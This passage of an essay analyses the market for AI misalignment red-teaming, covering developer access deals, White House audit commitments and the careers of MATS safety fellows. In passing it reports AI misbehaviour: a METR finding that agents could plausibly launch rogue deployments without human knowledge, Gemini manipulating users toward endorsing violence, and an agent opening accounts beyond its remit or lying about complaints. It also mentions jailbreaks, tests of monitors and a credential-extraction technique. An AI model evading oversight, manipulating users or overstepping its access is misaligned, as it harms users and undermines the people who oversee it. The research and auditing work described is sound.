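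Much misalignment work isn't red-teaming in the usual sense. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes eight assessments of a single company's models, risk reports or monitoring. Four of them reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself, two tested models before release, and two attacked monitoring systems.

Anthropic's agreement with Faculty is the clearest evidence that a developer will pay outsiders for misalignment red-teaming. It also shows why some sellers hold back. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has said publicly that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If the most trusted testers refuse payment from the companies with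 the most reason to hire them, sales will stay low despite high demand.

Investors and buyers may value related skills highly. The blog post on OpenAI's agreements cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. CrowdStrike reportedly paid less than a fiftieth of that for Dreadnode. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, which developers can also use to debug training, so the price wouldn't have been for misalignment testing alone.

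Limited access is still the strongest argument that the market is unhealthy, though access has improved. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written when METR was still running informal pilots, said that developers had made no formal commitments to give METR access. Six METR researchers now have laptops, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, which has given up its right to block their publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers about the removal. SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, needs permission to publish.

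OpenAI's terms are tighter. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment but for now will study one training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI says its assessors will get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including training data and source code.

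Outsiders also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand, who owns the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the agreement and called models going rogue "an actual business risk". If other security firms agree with Strand, they may start offering such tests.

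### What the White House audits must cover

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announcement doesn't list any tests the auditor must run.

The companies also agreed to announce a process for controls that monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas". *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement more fully and names cybersecurity and biosecurity among those areas. The stated purpose is to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which fits the Hugging Face incident well. It would also cover the bank's agent if it opened accounts it had no reason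 to see, but probably not if it lied about complaints it was allowed to handle.

These controls are internal, however, and the statement doesn't tell the outside auditor to test them. The accord the companies signed in September is a little broader. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the accord committed them to "four layers of controls and audits", one of which is outside audits, to ensure that models act as intended. An auditor could reasonably read this as including misalignment, but could also satisfy it by interviewing managers and checking that written procedures exist.

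The commitments should create work for auditing firms within weeks, but they are voluntary, so a company that chose a narrow audit would face criticism at most. How much of the work goes to people who test models will depend on contracts the companies negotiate themselves, and a large accounting firm might find a paperwork audit easier to staff. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that outside audits will constrain companies even if a law requires them.

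### Two pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic announced two delays on November 30, 2026, one about misuse and one partly about alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Amodei's essay, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It will use the extra time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the training delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

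The release pause holds back models that customers could otherwise buy, so Anthropic loses sales until its filters improve. It therefore urgently needs new jailbreaks to show where the filters fail. The training delay postpones a model that doesn't exist yet, so the loss is much harder to see in sales figures. Amodei still called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are often only a few months apart.

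It is also unclear how much of the training delay is about alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found an earlier account of the delay in Anthropic's October IPO filing, where the company described a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights against theft. Alignment may have been a second reason all along, or Anthropic may have added it later. Outsiders can't check the original schedule or decide when the work is good enough.

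Anthropic can measure progress on misuse by running known attacks and harmless questions through its filters and counting the mistakes. Alignment has no equally simple measure, because a model that passes every test may be well behaved or may have recognized the tests. A red-teamer could show an employer that they shortened a delay much more easily if they worked on the filters.

### Is it the risk, the buyer or the proof?

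The kind of risk explains little about who funds and does the testing. The EU appears to have given loss of control and CBRN the same budget, and both contracts went largely to nonprofits. Like misalignment testers, CBRN testers have no obvious customers among banks or shops, and they rely on governments, donors and a few developers, much as METR does. But companies such as CrowdStrike already sell monitoring that would catch some misaligned behavior.

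The type of buyer explains much more. Ordinary companies buy tests for losses they would bear and could prevent, such as those from prompt injection. Someone else has to pay for tests for other losses, whether the failure begins with a malicious user or with the model.

Whether a finding can be proved matters most for how researchers get paid. FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, and Google then cut the model's compliance by more than 50 percentage points, a drop both sides could measure. METR's main finding in its risk report was that agents inside AI companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That finding is a considered judgment based on unusual access, which a bounty could not reward. A buyer has to pay for the researchers'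 time and trust their conclusions, which favors salaries, grants and long engagements over sales of individual findings.

Some misalignment work is easy to verify. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI. One is that the company could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, which testers can check by planting examples and seeing which ones the monitors miss. Another is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer, which no single experiment could settle. A freelancer with a security background has a much better chance of selling tests of monitoring than tests of incentives.

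New laws may soon show whether a lack of buyers is holding back misalignment red-teaming. California's governor recently signed two bills on independent verification of AI companies, one creating a framework for it and the other a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in Congress would provide for licensed verifiers. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, which would move more of the loss onto the companies that can fix the models. None of these changes would make deception easier to prove, so if misalignment testers start winning many more contracts, the earlier shortage of work was mainly due to a lack of buyers.

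## What career records of AI safety fellows show

If misalignment testing has few buyers, people who trained for it may end up testing for jailbreaks and prompt injection instead. AI safety fellowships are a good place to check this because they publish figures on what their alumni do next. The main example is MATS, a large research fellowship based in Berkeley and London. Some of its alumni have gone into commercial red-teaming, but the published figures don't show how many.

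### What MATS counts as success

MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals, to spend 12 weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor. When it invited applications for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in "AI safety/security" and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. By September 2026, MATS had 631 alumni and had lowered its figure for those working directly in AI safety/security to 75%.

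MATS changed whose careers it counted, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving the field. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS gave the 80% only for people who had graduated before 2025, while the 75% also covers the 2025 graduates. MATS had 446 alumni near the end of 2025 and was taking about 100 fellows twice a year, so roughly 200 of them graduated that year. If 80% of the older graduates still work in the field, about 69% of the 2025 graduates do, and the rest may still be looking for jobs.

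The 10% figure is vaguer because Ryan Kidd of MATS has also described the same 10% as founders of AI safety "orgs or teams", which could include someone who started a group inside a large company. MATS's examples include Apollo Research and Timaeus, a research organization that studies how models develop during training, so a "startup" on this list may have no commercial product.

The category "AI safety/security" is also too broad to answer the question. A graduate who tests the bank's customer-service agent for prompt injection and one who studies whether models deceive their developers would both count toward the 75%. That is about 335 of the 446 people who had graduated by the end of 2025, and the percentage would be the same whether 300 of those 335 worked on misalignment or only 30.

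MATS lists Haize Labs, METR and Apollo Research among the organizations that have hired its alumni. Haize Labs red-teams AI models for clients in any industry, so at least one fellow has entered this market. But Built In's *Haize Labs* page lists only 10 employees, so the company can't have hired many fellows.

Some fellows already work on misuse or security during the program. MATS's main technical track includes red-teaming as well as interpretability and control, and its biosecurity track includes testing biological AI models for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, a paper on the MATS site described a way to make a developer's weaker models reveal the hidden reasoning of its stronger ones. The researchers recovered 182 login credentials from logs that developers had posted publicly. If one of these researchers later joined a security firm, calling that a move away from misalignment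 research would be misleading.

### What LinkedIn profiles add

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines the careers of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them for nonprofits. That would leave fewer than 40% of the whole group working on AI safety for companies or governments. This share includes safety teams at AI developers, so commercial red-teaming firms could employ only part of it.

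Clay also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI developers outside their safety teams. These jobs could include building more capable models, which some people in AI safety consider worse than leaving the field.

These numbers are rough. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and, without a formal definition of working in AI safety, admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". Some people in the group were still fellows. Another 11% went on to a second fellowship, and it isn't clear whether Clay counted that as working in the field.

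Clay could also find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left AI safety has less reason to mention it. If half of all alumni were missing from the data and only 50% of the missing alumni worked in the field, the true share among all alumni would be 65%.

An unsigned online analysis of a 2025 MATS alumni survey breaks down employers by cohort, but its percentages are poor evidence of where fellows go. Alumni chose whether to respond, and those with good jobs were probably more willing. The groups had between 4 and 20 people, so one person could change a result by up to 25 percentage points. The categories also overlap, since a safety researcher at Anthropic could count as working at both a leading lab and an AI safety organization.

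### Three careers from one cohort

The winter 2022–23 MATS cohort had 58 fellows, and at least three of them went on to work connected with red-teaming.

Quentin Feuillade-Montixi had no academic background. By his account in MATS's *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*, he worked as a contractor for METR, evaluating GPT-4 before its release, and then co-founded PRISM Eval, where he created an automated red-teaming system. He presented it at the AI summit in Paris and has since started another company, WeaveMind.

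Feuillade-Montixi also mentions independent red-teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic in *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*, his profile on an AI safety research forum. His posts there suggest he was interested in jailbreaks from the start. In February 2023 he wrote about defending a chatbot against them, and that November about an attack that gives a model a persona and works on several models.

METR is now known for studying loss of control, but it says its research has historically focused on what agents can do, and only more recently on whether they might do things nobody intended. Feuillade-Montixi may therefore never have tested for misalignment, so his career may not show a move from misalignment research to misuse testing.

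Asa Cooper Stickland went from the same cohort into misalignment testing. According to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, Stickland earned a PhD at Edinburgh and did postdoctoral research at New York University before joining the UK's AI Security Institute. Stickland's work there includes red-teaming control measures and building model organisms of misalignment.

The third fellow, Marius Hobbhahn, founded Apollo Research. He had a PhD in machine learning and worked on interpretability during the fellowship, not on attacking models. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the program let the founders get to know one another's work before committing to anything.

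An earlier fellow, Johannes Treutlein, took longer to reach a similar job. He joined MATS in summer 2022, began a PhD at Berkeley, and has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic since 2024.

One jailbreaker with no academic background was able to sell red-teaming within a couple of years of the fellowship, while the three people who went to work on misalignment had all started or finished a PhD. Their PhDs fit OpenAI's request for a strong research record. But MATS chooses which careers to feature on its website, so these four successes are little evidence of how the other fellows fared.

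### Arriving from security or trust and safety

Someone with a good enough jailbreak may not need a fellowship. Denis Shilov thought of a universal jailbreak while watching a crime thriller in late 2024 (Nolan, 2026, *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*). He now runs White Circle, a Paris startup that aims to stop AI models from going rogue at work and has backers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His skill at misusing models thus seems to have led to a product that may also catch misaligned behavior.

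Moves in the other direction, from trust and safety into misalignment research, are harder to document. MATS welcomes applicants with backgrounds in cybersecurity, and the chief scientist of the security company Asymmetric Security mentors fellows on security and dangerous capabilities, according to MATS's *Alex Chan*. A careers page from Harvard University (2026) lists the Trust and Safety Professional Association and the Integrity Institute alongside 80,000 Hours and Successif, which give AI safety career advice. A trust-and-safety worker could find both communities through that page, but it isn't evidence that anyone has changed fields.

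Moving into AI safety may also be hard for people with long careers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy. They called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Most of the interviews concerned technical AI safety. MATS found that many organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even when they had money to hire. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and gave more weight to a recommendation from a researcher they knew than to a degree or a publication.

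This suggests that a lack of funding may not fully explain why misalignment work is scarce. More contracts wouldn't create many junior jobs if nobody had time to train new hires. A shortage of mentors could also push fellows toward misuse testing, because a new graduate without a well-known mentor's recommendation can still show an employer a list of successful attacks.

The interviews also suggest that fellows have trouble getting some jobs at AI developers. People who build safety measures into products need to improve one behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Developers often fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Outsiders have a better chance in safety research, especially if they know how to evaluate language models.

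The MATS report updates one from May 2024. Employers still want "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but many expect AI to take over much of that work within a few years. They expect to need more "connectors", who come up with new agendas. When a reader asked how accurate the 2024 report had been, MATS said it hadn't formally checked. The newer predictions could also be wrong, and they come from a small group that MATS selected.

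### The records that would settle it

Measuring moves between misuse and misalignment work would require five facts about each job change: the person's previous role, their new role, what they test for, who pays, and when they moved. Even the career descriptions from MATS and Nolan lack some of these facts.

| Person | Previous role | New role | Target tested | Funder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
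| Feuillade-Montixi | METR contractor | Co-founder, PRISM Eval | Probably misuse | Unclear | After early 2023 |
| Stickland | Postdoctoral researcher | Research scientist, AI Security Institute | Misalignment | UK government | Unclear |
| Treutlein | PhD student | Alignment stress-testing, Anthropic | Misalignment | Anthropic | 2024 |
| Shilov | Unclear | Founder, White Circle | Misuse, perhaps misalignment | Investors | After late 2024 |

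The previous role matters because a researcher who leaves Apollo for a red-teaming company has left misalignment research, while a student who joins the same company has not. Job titles don't show what someone tests for, so a survey would have to ask. It should also let people divide their time among targets, since a tester might spend three days a week on prompt injection and two on deception. The funder's name would show whether a misalignment researcher had found a paying customer or still relied on donors, and dates would show whether moves increased after an event such as a large funding round.

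Researchers would also need to track moves in both directions, because a count of departures alone could make a growing field appear to be losing people. For example, if 100 fellows work on misalignment and 300 on misuse, 10 might move from misalignment to misuse in a year while 15 move the other way. Misalignment researchers would be twice as likely to switch (10% against 5%), but their field would gain five people.

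Much of this information would be easy to collect. MATS already tracks its alumni, and Clay shares the LinkedIn data on request. Adding two questions to an alumni survey, on the target tested and the source of funding, would help a lot. Non-disclosure agreements would prevent some red-teamers from naming their clients, but most could probably say whether they tested for misuse or misalignment.

### Is a move into misuse work a loss?

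The argument that it is a loss starts with why donors fund the training. MATS says it focuses on reducing risks from unaligned AI, and Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. If 75% of fellows stay in AI safety or security, the cost is $54,400 for each one who stays. If only a third of all fellows ended up working on misalignment (an invented figure), a donor who cared only about that work would be paying $122,400 for each fellow doing it.

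A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* raised a similar concern about large AI labs, suggesting that the program's mentors, culture and selection process might produce fellows who disproportionately want to join them. The same could happen with security startups if more of their founders became mentors.

Other people see preventing misuse as part of AI safety work. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon could lead to a great many deaths, and stopping it is useful whether or not models ever escape human control. In December 2024, while the red-teaming company was his main project, Feuillade-Montixi argued in a post that investing in robust safety mechanisms is critical to reducing systemic risks.

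Misuse work can also build skills that misalignment research needs. A red-teamer who spends two years automating attacks for companies learns to write reliable software and handle large amounts of test data. They could later use both skills to test monitors meant to detect scheming. Employers told MATS that fellows often lacked experience with large production codebases. But someone who mostly rewords jailbreaks might find it hard to return to misalignment work without recent research to show.

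Pay alone is unlikely to draw researchers away from misalignment research permanently. Gray Swan advertised a much lower salary for a red-team engineer than OpenAI did for a misalignment researcher, so a fellow who could get either job would have a financial reason to choose the research job.

The field's loss therefore depends mostly on what the person would otherwise have done. A new graduate with no offer from a misalignment team gives up little by joining a security startup, and gains an income and some experience. When a senior researcher leaves, the field may also lose the work of several junior people that no one else has time to supervise.
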